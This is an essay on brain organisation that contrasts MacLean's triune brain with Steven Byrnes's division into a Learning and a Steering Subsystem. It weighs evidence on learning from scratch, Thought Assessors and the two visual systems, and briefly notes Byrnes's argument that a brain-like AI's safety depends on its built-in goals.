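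Cisek's boldest departure from MacLean is to place the hypothalamus above the cortex. His functional reason is that the hypothalamus regulates the general state of the body, such as hunger and sleep, and so determines what the rest of the brain has to achieve. His anatomical reason comes from the prosomere model, in which the telencephalon grows out of the same front part of the neural tube as the hypothalamus. On that basis, he treats the whole neocortex as a subdivision of a hypothalamic segment. The cell tracking by Manning and colleagues in chick embryos is evidence against the model's segments. The functional reason doesn't depend on that model, but it supports the more modest claim that the hypothalamus sets many of an animal's goals, while other circuits, including the cortex, influence which goal prevails.

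## What the learning and steering division claims

Cisek placed the hypothalamus above the cortex because it determines what the rest of the brain has to achieve. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who became an AI safety researcher, gives the hypothalamus a similar role, but he divides the brain by how its circuits become useful rather than by when they evolved. His Steering Subsystem consists of circuits that genes wire to do particular jobs, while the circuits in his far larger Learning Subsystem are no use to the animal until they have learned something.

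Byrnes divided the brain this way to reason about the motives of a future AI that works on the same principles. The central question of his series of posts, whose revision he announced in *A new version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety” is out!* (2026), is how people could use such an AI safely. He expects developers to copy the Learning Subsystem but write their own Steering Subsystem, which would determine the AI's motives.

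### Learning from scratch

In *"Learning from scratch" in the brain* (2022, revised 2026), Byrnes defines a part of the brain as learning from scratch if its outputs at first help the animal no more often than chance would, and become useful only through learning within the animal's lifetime. A blank flash drive fits this definition, and so does an artificial neural network whose connections start with random strengths, because it produces nonsense until training has adjusted them. For neuroscientists, Byrnes gives the example of the hippocampus, since even an animal whose hippocampus works well can't recall anything before it has stored something. He proposes that the whole cortex, the striatum and the cerebellum are memory systems in this broad sense.

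Under this definition, genes can still specify the rules by which connections change, the rules for turning stored information into output, and the large-scale wiring. They can also set how fast each region learns, and at what age. Similarly, engineers design convolutional networks to detect patterns among neighbouring pixels anywhere in an image. This design makes some patterns easier to learn than others, but the network still recognises nothing until it has trained. According to Byrnes, even a cortex with 50,000 different learning rules in 50,000 places would count as learning from scratch, so he is not claiming that the cortex is a blank slate.

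The definition also allows for behaviour that is typical of a species. Byrnes imagines a bird that hatches with a circuit for judging whether a song is good, but no instructions for singing one. The bird could learn to sing by trial and error. Every member of the species might end up with much the same song, and biologists would reasonably call it innate, although each bird had to learn how to sing it.

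The definition excludes a hardwired circuit with one adjustable setting. Byrnes calls such a setting an "idiosyncratic mutable variable". In the mouse hypothalamus, for example, a connection grows stronger each time the animal wins a fight, which makes the mouse more aggressive. The connection works as a tally of victories, but the genes have already fixed the circuit's purpose. Another circuit in the hypothalamus raises a rat's appetite for salt after repeated shortages. The superior colliculus has a mechanism that keeps its maps of sights, sounds and eye movements aligned, and Byrnes guesses that it might need about eight settings.

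Byrnes distinguishes these cases from learning from scratch by the number of adjustable values and the effect of enlarging the system. A learning system may have millions of adjustable values, and a larger one would probably perform better after training, whereas enlarging a tally makes no sense. The chemistry of the synapses may be identical in both. Byrnes accepts that the two categories could blend into each other, but says every real example he has come across falls clearly into one of them. That is an impression from his reading, and nobody has tested it systematically.

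Byrnes often describes the learning parts as useless at birth, which he calls an oversimplification. A fetus can already learn from sounds, its own movements and perhaps waves of spontaneous activity in the retina. By three months, a baby has been awake for about 4 million seconds. An early skill therefore doesn't refute the hypothesis unless researchers show both that the baby didn't learn it and that the cortex, striatum or cerebellum produces it.

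One commenter on the post asked when the brain's starting state is supposed to exist, since cells migrate, connect and respond to signals at the same time. Byrnes replied by imagining a program that does the same useful things as the neocortex, for the same reasons, and asking whether it might look like an algorithm that learns from scratch. This avoids having to pick a moment in development, but makes the claim harder to test because no such program exists.

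### Which structures belong where

Byrnes's Learning Subsystem consists of the cortex, the "extended striatum" and the cerebellum. He uses "cortex" for the whole pallium, so it includes the hippocampus and the pallial part of the amygdala as well as the neocortex. The extended striatum includes the caudate and putamen, the parts usually associated with movement, as well as the nucleus accumbens, the lateral septum and the rest of the amygdala. The Steering Subsystem consists of the hypothalamus, the brainstem and a few smaller structures such as the habenula, the pineal gland and parts of the pallidum. Byrnes allows for minor exceptions, possibly including the olfactory bulb.

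He estimates that the cortex and striatum make up about 80 percent of the volume of the human brain and the cerebellum about 10 percent, and he puts the total learning share at over 90 percent. His original figure was 96 percent, because he had counted the entire telencephalon and the thalamus. In 2024 he removed the pallidum, parts of which he now regards as an extension of the brainstem's arousal system. He also removed the thalamus, which helps the cortex to learn but has other functions too. Counting neurons instead of volume would change the estimate, since the cerebellum contains more than half of the brain's neurons in a tenth of its volume.

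| Structure | MacLean's layer | Byrnes's subsystem |
|---|---|---|
| Neocortex, apart from the cingulate | Neomammalian | Learning |
| Cingulate cortex | Limbic | Learning |
| Hippocampus | Limbic | Learning |
| Amygdala | Limbic | Learning |
| Septum | Limbic | Learning (lateral part) |
| Hypothalamus | Limbic | Steering |
| Striatum | Reptilian | Learning |
| Pallidum | Reptilian | Partly Steering; the rest could go either way |
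| Brainstem | Partly reptilian in 1965, later beneath all three layers | Steering |
| Cerebellum | Not a main part of any layer | Learning |
| Thalamus | Not a main part of any layer | Not wholly in either |

In *Two subsystems* (2022, revised 2026), Byrnes admits that his Steering Subsystem "looks suspiciously like" MacLean's reptilian brain. It resembles the popular version, the brainstem, more than MacLean's later reptilian complex, because Byrnes puts the striatum in the Learning Subsystem with the neocortex. He also splits the limbic system, putting the hypothalamus in the Steering Subsystem and nearly everything else in the Learning Subsystem. He does not treat the Steering Subsystem as older, because he thinks the first vertebrates had simple versions of both.

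Byrnes also thinks that flexible intelligence requires a very large Learning Subsystem. He uses the telencephalon as a rough measure of its size. The telencephalon makes up 87 percent of the brain in humans, 79 percent in chimpanzees, 77 percent in some parrots, 51 percent in chickens, 45 percent in crocodiles and 22 percent in frogs. The parrots are the most informative case because they are only distantly related to apes. But the neocortex takes up a larger share of larger mammal brains whatever the animal's abilities, so some of the difference between species may reflect brain size. The measure also leaves out the cerebellum and includes the pallidum.

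### How steering works

Byrnes compares the inborn rules of the Steering Subsystem to "business logic", a programmers' term for code that implements specific practical requirements, such as attaching the right form to a Californian tax return. One of the brain's rules is to get goosebumps when cold. Another is that when an animal is undernourished, the Steering Subsystem makes it feel hungry, reduces its fertility and sensitivity to pain, and starts to reward the cortex for getting food.

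The Steering Subsystem steers learning through rewards. A single learning algorithm can become good at chess or at Go, depending on which game it gets rewards for. Byrnes thinks that humans and squirrels likewise have broadly similar learning algorithms but different rewards. In his example, which he calls oversimplified, a human brainstem might send a reward for gaining status, and a squirrel's might send one for burying nuts in autumn. The Steering Subsystem can also produce behaviour directly, which is useful if an animal needs the behaviour from birth or if a single mistake could kill it.

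People care about debt, popularity and soy sauce, although the hypothalamus and brainstem contain no representation of them. The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone, who presented Byrnes's model to a wider audience in Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, gives the example of making an embarrassing mistake in front of a scientist one admires. The shame presumably depends on an inborn reaction, but no inborn circuit can recognise an admired scientist.

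Byrnes proposes a set of circuits called Thought Assessors, which he expects to find mainly in the extended striatum. Each one receives signals from many neurons in the Learning Subsystem and learns to predict one signal from the Steering Subsystem, such as the one for goosebumps or flight. Inputs that don't improve the prediction lose their influence. After enough experience, a learned concept can set off an inborn reaction, even though the Steering Subsystem still has no representation of the concept.

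Laughter is one of Byrnes's most developed examples. He proposes that circuits in the hypothalamus trigger it when an animal detects slight signs of danger but is otherwise safe, as in tickling or play fighting. A Thought Assessor that learns to predict laughter could then respond to more abstract mixtures of threat and safety, such as a joke about an awkward situation. Marblestone reports that experiments on tickled rats have found circuits for laughter. The step from tickling to jokes remains a hypothesis, and he describes the overall theory as far from validated in its details.

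### Why a mouse needs two visual systems

The visual cortex and the superior colliculus both process signals from the eyes. In *The Accidental Mind*, the neuroscientist David Linden treats this duplication as clumsy design resulting from evolution's lack of foresight. Byrnes argues that an animal with separate learning and steering subsystems needs both visual structures, and he gives the example of a mouse that runs from an expanding dark shape.

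1. A dark shape that expands in the upper part of a mouse's view often means that a bird is diving at it. A mouse that had to learn this from experience might not survive the first lesson, so natural selection favours an inborn response.
2. To build an inborn response, genes have to connect neurons that detect the shape with neurons that make the mouse run.
3. The visual cortex learns from scratch. It finds patterns in whatever the eyes send, and then patterns among those patterns. Some of its neurons may come to stand for expanding dark shapes, but genes do not determine which ones, and perhaps none will.
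4. Genes therefore can't connect the right cortical neurons to the escape circuit in advance.
5. The inborn response needs a separate detector, made of neurons whose role the genes do fix. In mice, this detector is in the superior colliculus.

A hardwired detector can't replace the cortex, because many useful patterns are too specific for evolution to have prepared an animal for them. Byrnes gives the example of the smell of one particular tree.

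The same reasoning should apply to the other senses. For taste, Byrnes pairs an area of the cortex with a nucleus in the medulla, which fits the finding that rats still reject bitter liquids after surgeons disconnect the forebrain. For smell, he pairs the olfactory cortex and amygdala with a little-known pathway that seems to give the Steering Subsystem direct access to odours. Fruit flies also send odour signals to both the mushroom body, where the fly learns about smells, and the lateral horn.

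The argument explains why two visual systems are useful, but not why mice came to have them. Mice inherited the colliculus from early vertebrates, which already used it for escape, and that would explain its presence even if the cortex had its own inborn detectors. Step 4 applies only to connections that exist before learning. Once a mouse has fled a few times, a Thought Assessor could also link cortical neurons to the escape response.

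The argument depends mostly on step 3, for which Byrnes offers several kinds of evidence. One is the similarity of different areas of the neocortex. If they all run roughly the same algorithm, learning from different inputs would explain why some end up handling vision and others language. In Kawasaki's interview *Jeff Hawkins*, Hawkins, an engineer turned brain researcher whose writings influenced Byrnes, describes an experiment in which researchers rerouted the connections of ferrets so that signals from the eyes reached the part of the cortex that normally handles hearing. The animals used it to see. The experiment is good evidence that the auditory cortex can adapt to another sense, but it doesn't establish that the cortex is useless before it has learned anything, because a cortex with some inborn abilities could also adapt.

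A more technical argument concerns granule cells, tiny neurons that mix incoming signals in many different combinations, which helps the brain tell similar patterns apart. The human cerebellum has about 50 billion granule cells, and Byrnes doubts that a genome of less than a gigabyte could specify the connections of each one. He thinks that within a small cluster, chance decides which cell connects to which input. If so, evolution could not give the neurons that receive the mixed signals useful settings in advance, and they have to learn what the signals mean. The direct evidence comes from fruit flies, in which genetically identical animals have different connections in the mushroom body. Byrnes says he isn't sure whether the same is true of vertebrates.

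He also cites a 2023 review by Mark Blumberg and Karen Adolph, who conclude that the cortex does not control a newborn's eye, face, head and limb movements. They conclude that it gains that control slowly, during the first year and beyond. Their conclusion supports his claim as it applies to movement, but the cortex might still process sights or sounds usefully before it controls movement.

Byrnes finds learning from scratch convincing mainly because he has assumed it for years and keeps finding satisfying explanations of other facts about the brain. This should persuade other people less, since those who start from a different assumption may find their own explanations just as satisfying. He expects strong disagreement from evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, who think that evolution has equipped the mind with specialised abilities. Other opponents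 compare the cortex to an AI model that evolution has already trained and that experience then adjusts. On either view, cortical neurons could have useful roles before an animal learns anything, so step 3 would fail.

### Other versions of the division

Hawkins, who founded the computer company Palm before turning to neuroscience, divides the brain into old and new. He told Kawasaki that the new brain is the neocortex, which he puts at 70 percent of the human brain's volume, and the old brain is everything else. His old brain therefore includes the hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum, which Byrnes groups with the neocortex. Hawkins says the neocortex builds a model of the world out of about 150,000 smaller models. He also says it can't move muscles directly and has to act through the old brain. People can decide to hold their breath, for example, but only until the old brain takes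 over again. His account understates the cortex's role in movement, since mammals have developed more direct pathways from the cortex to the spinal cord.

Hawkins describes a "battle" between primitive needs and rational thought, which is close to MacLean's claim that the layers conflict. Byrnes objects that this contradicts Hawkins's own theory. In *A Thousand Brains*, Hawkins writes that the neocortex's model of the world has no goals or values, but he also describes an intelligent self in the neocortex that hopes for a better future and is trapped by the old brain. If the model has no goals, it can't hope for anything. Byrnes concludes that all motives, including the wish to understand the universe, ultimately come from the Steering Subsystem. On his account, when curiosity competes with hunger, the conflict is between two inborn drives, not between a rational part of the brain and a primitive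 one.

In *Self-tuition as an essential design feature of the brain* (2022), David Leopold and Bruno Averbeck, neuroscientists at the US National Institute of Mental Health, call the hypothalamus the tutor and the telencephalon the student. A newborn has a few inborn drives and a bias towards certain stimuli, such as faces in primates. The drives make it explore, and the resulting experience shapes the adaptable circuits of the telencephalon. Play and conflict, for instance, train the circuits that an adult uses in social life. As the telencephalon learns, it takes over more of the animal's behaviour and can override the drives.

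In the simplest form of this theory, the hypothalamus could train the telencephalon without sending it any signals, just by making the animal seek out useful experiences. Byrnes puts more emphasis on rewards and other training signals. Leopold and Averbeck think that real brains use both methods, because the hypothalamus has connections to the telencephalon, some of them through the thalamus, and influences the dopamine system. They also suggest that this partnership was preserved during evolution partly because the two regions share a segment in the prosomere model, but the cell tracking in chick embryos weakens this point.

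Leopold and Averbeck don't claim, as Byrnes does, that the telencephalon is useless at first. In primates, its basic components and connections are in place at birth, and synapses then multiply for months or years before declining to adult levels. The two accounts are compatible because Byrnes's definition allows inborn wiring. But a cortex that could already do something useful at birth would be a problem for Byrnes's account and not for Leopold and Averbeck's.

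Marblestone came to the subject from machine learning. In 2016 he proposed that evolution had given the brain many specific cost functions, measures of error that a learning system tries to reduce, and that these train different parts of the cortex. In Asterisk, he adopts Byrnes's two subsystems and concentrates on the training signals. Rewards for survival or reproduction would arrive too late to teach an animal anything, so he expects evolution to have provided many intermediate rewards, for food, warmth, play and social contact. He points out that fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, each signalling to its own compartments of the mushroom body. This is good evidence that an insect brain can use many training signals.

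He also cites a 2023 study by Fei Chen's group, which found that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus and brainstem. A part of the brain that holds many separate inborn rules would need many specialised cell types, while a general learning system could work with fewer. The finding fits the theory, but these regions also control breathing, hormones, body temperature and much else, so they might need as many cell types even if they did not train the rest of the brain.

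Songbirds show that training signals can themselves depend on learning. A young bird memorises an adult's song and then practises, and its dopamine neurons respond to whether each note comes closer to the memory or further from it. Marblestone reports that the same circuits suppress the error signals when the bird sings to a mate. Although the urge to copy an adult may be inborn, the bird learns the standard its brain uses to judge each note. Marblestone thinks the bird first develops something like a Thought Assessor for how well its song matches the adult's, and then uses it to train its own singing.

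## Which objections to MacLean apply to the learning and steering division

Byrnes calls the triune brain "rubbish". He objects that MacLean's layers make neither functional nor embryological sense. Drawing on Cisek, he adds that the history is wrong because the earliest vertebrates, half a billion years ago, already had forerunners of all three layers. He still wants to keep the idea that a part of the brain with inborn responses guides a part that learns, though he and MacLean disagree about whether there are two parts or three and what belongs in each. He writes that Hawkins, the AI researcher Dileep George and Elon Musk tell a similar story but have kept the misleading terms "old brain" and "new brain".

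Byrnes rejects MacLean's theory, but his division could still repeat its mistakes. It could assume a false evolutionary sequence, treat living animals as steps towards humans, group unrelated structures together, or treat connected circuits as rival minds.

### Whether one part has to be older

MacLean's theory depended on the order in which the layers evolved, so it was refuted by the discovery that lampreys have both basal ganglia and a pallium. This objection does not apply to Byrnes's division, which depends on whether a structure learns from scratch within an animal's lifetime, regardless of when the structure evolved.

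Byrnes also makes a historical claim. He thinks the first vertebrates had a simple learning algorithm in the pallium, the forerunner of the cortex, and that forerunners of the hypothalamus and brainstem steered it. Lampreys have all these parts, which supports his claim. But a homologous part can change its function, so anatomy can't show whether the first pallium was useless until it had learned something.

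He also suspects that the cortex is homologous to the mushroom body of insects, which would make the division about 700 million years old. He mentions a 2010 study of nematodes that found one pathway for learning about smells and another for inborn responses to them. He says he is no expert on nematodes and doesn't know whether their learning pathway learns from scratch.

Cisek's account of brain evolution supports Byrnes's history less well than Byrnes suggests. Cisek thinks the telencephalon began as an outgrowth of the hypothalamus, and he compares the neural tube of amphioxus to a hypothalamus, hindbrain and spinal cord. If he is right, the main steering structures are older than the cortex and striatum, and the mushroom body probably resembles the cortex through convergent evolution. Byrnes would then have to correct his history, but he could still divide the brain into learning and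 steering parts.

The objection about sequence applies to Hawkins's terms but not to Byrnes's division. Hawkins told Kawasaki that he uses the term "old brain" because some of its parts are evolutionarily older. Some are, since the six-layered neocortex is unique to mammals. But the term also suggests that the rest of the brain has stayed as it was, an idea that goes back to Edinger. Pessoa and colleagues recount that in 1896 Edinger asked his readers to imagine fitting a reptile's brain inside a marsupial's. He called the difference between them the "new encephalon", and thought that in a cat the old one persisted unchanged beneath it. Byrnes points out that the human cerebellum and thalamus, both in Hawkins's old brain, have also grown much larger than those of chimpanzees.

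### The ladder view and the size of the telencephalon

Byrnes uses figures for the telencephalon as evidence that flexible intelligence needs a very large Learning Subsystem. These figures are easier to compare as ratios, because percentages close to 100 make differences look small.

| Animal | Telencephalon's share of the brain | Telencephalon compared with the rest of the brain |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 87% | 6.7 times as large |
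| Chimpanzee | 79% | 3.8 times |
| Some parrots | 77% | 3.3 times |
| Chicken | 51% | About equal |
| Crocodile | 45% | 0.8 times |
| Frog | 22% | 0.3 times |

Humans and chimpanzees belong to one branch of the evolutionary tree, and parrots, chickens and crocodiles to another, although the order of the list makes it look like a ladder with humans at the top. The frog's lineage split off before these two branches separated. We therefore can't infer from the figures for frogs and crocodiles how large the telencephalon was in our ancestors. The list also contains only about two independent cases of great enlargement, one in mammals and one in birds, so it is weaker evidence for a pattern than six independent cases would be.

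Brain size accounts for part of the pattern. A mammal might have equal volumes of neocortex and core. On the trend Imam and colleagues measured, a relative with ten times as much core would have about 25 times as much neocortex, so the neocortex would make up 71 percent of their combined volume instead of 50 percent. This scaling may explain some of the difference between chimpanzees and humans.

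The parrots' high proportion of telencephalon is harder to explain by brain size, because their brains are far smaller than a chimpanzee's but have nearly the same proportion. Two lineages known for flexible behaviour have thus separately evolved a proportionally large telencephalon, as one would expect if such behaviour requires one.

However, Byrnes's conclusion is about the size of the Learning Subsystem, while the figures give only its proportion of the brain. A large brain with an average proportion of telencephalon could contain more learning tissue than a small brain with a high one. Neuron counts are a better measure, since parrots pack many neurons into a small space. A comparison by Tegan McCaslin, which Byrnes cites in a review of Hawkins's *A Thousand Brains*, supports his view better than the percentages do. McCaslin found no obvious difference in intelligence between birds and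 primates with similar numbers of neurons in the pallium or neocortex.

The percentages also leave the cerebellum, about a tenth of the human brain, out of the learning part, where Byrnes puts it. They would therefore understate the amount of learning tissue in an animal with an unusually large cerebellum.

The objection doesn't show that Byrnes believes in an evolutionary ladder, since he writes that both subsystems have become much more elaborate in our lineage and doesn't treat frogs as ancestors. It weakens one piece of his evidence but not the division itself. It also counts against a passage in *A Thousand Brains* where Hawkins describes a crocodile's brain as roughly equivalent to ours without a proper neocortex. A crocodile has a large pallium of its own, much of it in the dorsal ventricular ridge.

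### Grouping by origin or by function

Byrnes's objection that MacLean's layers make no embryological sense also applies to his own Learning and Steering Subsystems. The Learning Subsystem combines the pallium and striatum, which come from the telencephalon, with the cerebellum, which comes from the hindbrain. The Steering Subsystem combines the hypothalamus with the midbrain and most of the hindbrain. If the front and rear of the brain come from separate populations of early cells, as Dundes and colleagues found, each subsystem contains tissue from both populations.

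MacLean's later scheme does better by this standard. His reptilian complex consisted mainly of the striatum and pallidum, which both come from the subpallium, and his neomammalian brain comes mostly from the dorsal pallium. Only his limbic system combines regions of different embryonic origin, namely parts of the pallium and the hypothalamus. Byrnes's complaint applies better to the popular version, which puts the brainstem and basal ganglia in a single layer.

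Byrnes can reply that he groups structures by how they compute, so they needn't share an origin. He mentions the olfactory bulb as a possible case where computation and origin conflict, because it belongs with the cortex in the embryo but supposedly does the job of a thalamus. The reply is fair, but MacLean's defenders could also make it. Rajmohan and Mohandas, for example, keep the limbic system as a functional concept. The limbic system fails as an emotional brain because of what its parts, especially the hippocampus, do. Byrnes's grouping must also be judged by what its parts do.

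Some functional evidence favours Byrnes. The mammalian cortex ranges from three layers in the hippocampus and olfactory areas to six in the neocortex, with intermediate forms. He argues that this gradual change makes sense if every region runs a variant of one learning algorithm. Two unrelated programs, such as one that sorts a list and one that solves logic problems, would have no useful intermediate forms. The argument is suggestive, but a gradual change in tissue doesn't guarantee a gradual change in computation. Imam and colleagues, for instance, think the hippocampus and olfactory cortex are wired differently from most of the neocortex. Byrnes's definition can accommodate that, because it allows many different learning algorithms.

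He makes a similar argument about the striatum. The same type of inhibitory cell, the medium spiny neuron, seems to occur throughout what he calls the extended striatum, and he suggests that these cells all learn to predict signals from the Steering Subsystem. He says nobody seems to have named the idea of "striatal uniformity" before him, and that no one has reviewed the evidence for it.

Pessoa and colleagues support one part of this grouping, reporting that the central amygdala shares its embryonic origin with the striatum and has similar neurons. But they also report that part of the medial amygdala comes from a newly recognised division of the telencephalon, between the subpallium and the hypothalamus, and contains many excitatory neurons that send signals elsewhere. Those neurons don't fit the striatal pattern, so Byrnes can't assume that they learn as striatal neurons do.

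Byrnes's grouping of the pallial part of the amygdala with the cortex is better supported. This part is so widely connected that Pessoa and colleagues regard it as a hub for many functions rather than a fear centre. Many researchers compare a richly connected region at the back of the nidopallium in birds to the mammalian prefrontal cortex, but Pessoa and colleagues think the pallial amygdala is the better comparison. If researchers can mistake an amygdala-like region for a prefrontal cortex, MacLean put the boundary between the emotional and reasoning layers in the wrong place.

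The objection to grouping therefore succeeds against Byrnes's embryological complaint but not yet against his division, which depends on whether each structure behaves as its subsystem requires. Byrnes has already moved the thalamus and part of the pallidum out of the Learning Subsystem, which was reasonable if their functions didn't fit. But if he reassigned every structure that didn't fit, no discovery could count against the theory.

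### Two parts of one mechanism

MacLean gave each layer its own intelligence, memory and subjectivity. Byrnes compares the learning and steering subsystems to two interlocking gears in one machine and warns against treating either as an agent. His reason comes from his model of decision-making, which he thinks applies to some extent to all vertebrates.

1. The cortex produces a thought. Byrnes uses the word for whatever the cortex as a whole is doing at that moment, such as perceiving, remembering or planning.
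2. The Thought Assessors convert the thought into a "scorecard" of predictions, such as whether it will lead to a sweet taste or to tears.
3. The Steering Subsystem combines the scorecard with its own information about pain, hunger and so on, and sends back a signal called valence, which marks the thought as good or bad.
4. A thought with high valence persists and can control the muscles. A thought with low valence gives way to another.

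Byrnes illustrates this with an imaginary fish swimming home to its cave. It reaches a gap in the kelp where it could turn towards a reef. For a fraction of a second, the thought of going to the reef replaces the thought of going to the cave. If the new thought has a lower valence, the old one returns and the fish swims on. To support the idea that animals consider options one after another, Byrnes cites a 2007 study in which Adam Johnson and David Redish recorded from the hippocampus of rats at a fork in a maze and found activity that corresponded to each route in turn.

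In this model, the Steering Subsystem doesn't understand caves or reefs and has no plans for the future. The Learning Subsystem understands them but can't sustain a thought without a favourable signal. Byrnes gives the example of a person who considers surgery to alter their own Steering Subsystem. The thought might receive a high valence, and the person might go ahead. He argues that it would be wrong to say one subsystem had outwitted the other, because the decision needed both.

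The objection that MacLean turned connected structures into separate brains doesn't apply. The two subsystems don't depend equally on each other, though. The Steering Subsystem can produce some behaviour alone, such as a mouse's escape from a looming shadow. The rat recordings support step 1, but they don't show that every thought needs approval from the hypothalamus or brainstem.

### Hawkins and Byrnes on where motives come from

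In *A Thousand Brains*, Hawkins compares the neocortex to a map, which has no motives of its own, and illustrates this with an imaginary conversation. The old brain says it is hungry, and the neocortex calmly offers two places to find food, one along a river and one across a field where tigers live. The old brain associates tigers with danger and reacts with alarm, so the neocortex drops the plan to cross the field. All the wanting and fearing takes place in the old brain, as in Byrnes's model.

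Later in the book, Hawkins abandons this division of labour when he writes of a self trapped by the old brain, which he calls "an ignorant brute". This image has a long history, and Pessoa and colleagues connect the search for emotion beneath the cortex with the Victorian belief that reason must suppress the beast within.

Byrnes answers that all motives come ultimately from the Steering Subsystem, "no exceptions". His example is a hunger striker, who may feel that the urge to eat comes from the body and that the desire for freedom comes from reason. Byrnes asks why this person cares about freedom and not about ironing the creases out of banknotes. If the answer is a further goal, the same question applies to that goal, and so on until something simply feels good or bad. Byrnes thinks that this feeling must come from an inborn drive. He adds that MuZero, a program that learns to play games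 from rewards, would act at random forever if its reward were always zero.

These arguments make it plausible that motives have an unlearned starting point, but they don't show where in the brain it is. An inborn preference in the cortex would end the chain of questions equally well. Byrnes's evidence about location comes mainly from rodents, in which researchers have found groups of hypothalamic cells that organise aggression and others that organise parenting and sociability. He expects the same to be true of humans. The rodent findings are good evidence that social motives can begin in the hypothalamus, but not that all of them do.

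Byrnes also argues from people with unusual motives. Some sociopaths can explain what is just or honourable without feeling any wish to act on it, which suggests that moral knowledge is separable from moral motivation. He also cites SM, a patient who has no amygdala and largely lacks negative social emotions, to show that intelligence doesn't depend on ordinary social instincts. Her case is awkward for his account of where those instincts come from, because he assigns the amygdala to the Learning Subsystem. He can explain it by supposing that she lost the Thought Assessors that connect social situations to inborn reactions. But she would also lack these emotions if the amygdala generated them itself, so her case doesn't favour either explanation.

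Byrnes uses "ultimately" to mean that inborn signals trained a person's learned values. One Thought Assessor learns to guess the valence of a thought, and the Steering Subsystem often just adopts the guess. When a reader asked whether, in such cases, all the information that directs thinking comes from the learned part of the brain, Byrnes replied that it basically does. A person's wishes at a given moment may therefore depend mostly on learned values.

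Another reader suggested that curiosity might come from how the telencephalon is organised. Byrnes answered that some circuit must turn activity in the telencephalon into reward. He conceded that if this circuit is a connection from the telencephalon to the brainstem, assigning it to one or the other is a little arbitrary, although in the examples he knows it makes more sense to count it with the brainstem and hypothalamus. To that extent, the rule that motives come only from the brainstem and hypothalamus depends on where one draws the boundary.

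A theory that doesn't divide the brain into a rational part and a brutish one still has to explain why people feel divided. Byrnes accepts that the hunger striker's desires for freedom and for food are not evenly matched. The desire for freedom can lead to planning, such as arranging to keep food out of reach, while hunger rarely does. He suggests that planning to control oneself involves thinking about oneself, which brings to mind how one would look to others. Inborn social reactions such as pride then strengthen the motivation to follow the plan. Byrnes has rewritten this explanation several times, most recently in June 2026, and it is among the least settled parts of his model.

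Objecting to an earlier version, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander argued that noble and base motives probably come from different places. He wrote that stimulants make it easier for him to choose what he calls the noble option, while alcohol, tiredness and stress make it harder. Byrnes replied that the brainstem assigns a lower value to any plan that requires concentration, and lowers it further when a person is tired. Self-control requires concentration, so tiredness would weaken it even if all motives had the same source. Both explanations fit the everyday observations, and choosing between them would require recordings or targeted experiments on the circuits.

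MacLean's fourth claim, about conflict, therefore reappears in Hawkins's account but not in Byrnes's, although Byrnes's subsystems can still produce opposite evaluations. Suppose an animal has learned that a cue predicts an unpleasantly salty taste, and then becomes short of salt. It has learned to expect something bad, but the Steering Subsystem overrides that prediction and treats the salt as good. This reverses MacLean's hierarchy, because the hardwired part corrects the learning part, and neither part represents reason.

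### The case against dividing the brain in two

Unlike MacLean, Byrnes doesn't divide the mind into instinct, emotion and reason. In his model, an emotion such as fear involves an inborn reaction in the Steering Subsystem and learned predictions of that reaction in the Learning Subsystem. He uses everyday words such as curiosity, guilt and disgust for inborn drives, but he doesn't expect each word to correspond to one circuit, so the objection that Pessoa and colleagues make to standard mental terms doesn't seem to apply. By a drive for altruism, for example, he means whatever inborn circuitry leads people to find some altruistic acts motivating, not the dictionary concept. His names for the drives are placeholders, and researchers could replace them without changing the division.

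A more serious objection is that any two-part division splits the brain's real functional units between the two parts. This is an inference from the work of Cisek and of Pessoa and colleagues, who have not themselves made this criticism of Byrnes.

In Cisek's account, an animal that has learned to flee from a particular predator relies on its pallium, basal ganglia and tectum together. Byrnes's boundary divides this loop, with the tectum on one side and the pallium and striatum on the other. It also divides the loop for feeding. On this view, separating the parts that learn from the parts that steer may be accurate, but it doesn't explain how any of these loops works.

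The wiring partly supports this argument. The paraventricular nucleus of the thalamus receives substantial input from the hypothalamus and brainstem, and exchanges signals with the prefrontal cortex, hippocampus and amygdala. The ventral tegmental area, a source of dopamine in the midbrain, receives input from the bed nucleus of the stria terminalis and influences the striatum, amygdala and prefrontal cortex. Structures on both sides of Byrnes's boundary also select between competing signals. Pessoa and colleagues list the tectum, thalamus and striatum among the structures that help select targets when an animal catches prey or avoids predators.

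The connections between the learning and steering parts have also changed during evolution. In amphibians and reptiles, the basal ganglia have prominent connections with the tectum and less extensive ones with the pallium. In birds and mammals, according to Pessoa and colleagues, the balance has shifted away from the tectum as new loops through the thalamus have developed. A critic could conclude that the brain has no fixed division of labour between a part that learns and a part that steers, because each lineage has reorganised its circuits in its own way.

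Byrnes has a good answer to the point about wiring. His theory requires the subsystems to exchange many signals, because training signals have to travel one way and predictions the other. He also accepts much of Cisek's account. He endorses a description of lampreys in which separate loops between pallium and striatum compete to track prey, flee or cling to a rock, and he treats this competition as one part of decision-making. He adds that the animal also compares whole thoughts one after another.

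An account of loops better explains how a grazing animal switches to flight, since it identifies the circuits involved at each moment, while Byrnes's division better explains how an inborn fear can become attached to something no ancestor ever met. The critic would be right to reject Byrnes's division only if learning from scratch and inborn function turned out to be thoroughly mixed within the same structures, and dense connections between the structures are not enough to show that.

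### Which conclusions depend on the anatomy

Several of Byrnes's conclusions would still be true even if he had assigned some structures to the wrong subsystem. His argument for two visual systems applies to any brain in which some part learns from scratch, as does his claim that learned concepts must be connected to inborn reactions. Neither depends on whether the learning part includes the amygdala or on which subsystem is older.

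Byrnes's main disagreement with Hawkins about AI doesn't depend on Byrnes being right about how the human brain works. Hawkins argues that a machine modelled on the neocortex would pose no threat to humanity by itself, because its model of the world is like a map, and a map has no goals. Byrnes accepts this but replies that nobody intends to build only a map. Hawkins himself writes that robots sent to build a settlement on Mars would need goals, or they might lie in the sun all day. Whether such a machine is safe depends on what its designers use to steer it. Byrnes's argument applies to any machine that combines a learned model with built-in goals.

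Other conclusions depend on assigning each structure to the correct part. The estimate that more than 90 percent of the human brain learns from scratch would fail if a large structure such as the striatum belonged to the steering part. So would the advice to look for inborn social drives in the hypothalamus and brainstem and not in the amygdala. The evidence therefore has to identify specific structures. Byrnes cites a 1991 review by John Morton and Mark Johnson, who concluded that mainly subcortical mechanisms control what newborn babies perceive and do. But "subcortical" includes the striatum and, by convention, nearly all of the amygdala, which Byrnes expects to be useless until they have learned. The review therefore supports him only if the mechanisms lie in the brainstem or hypothalamus.

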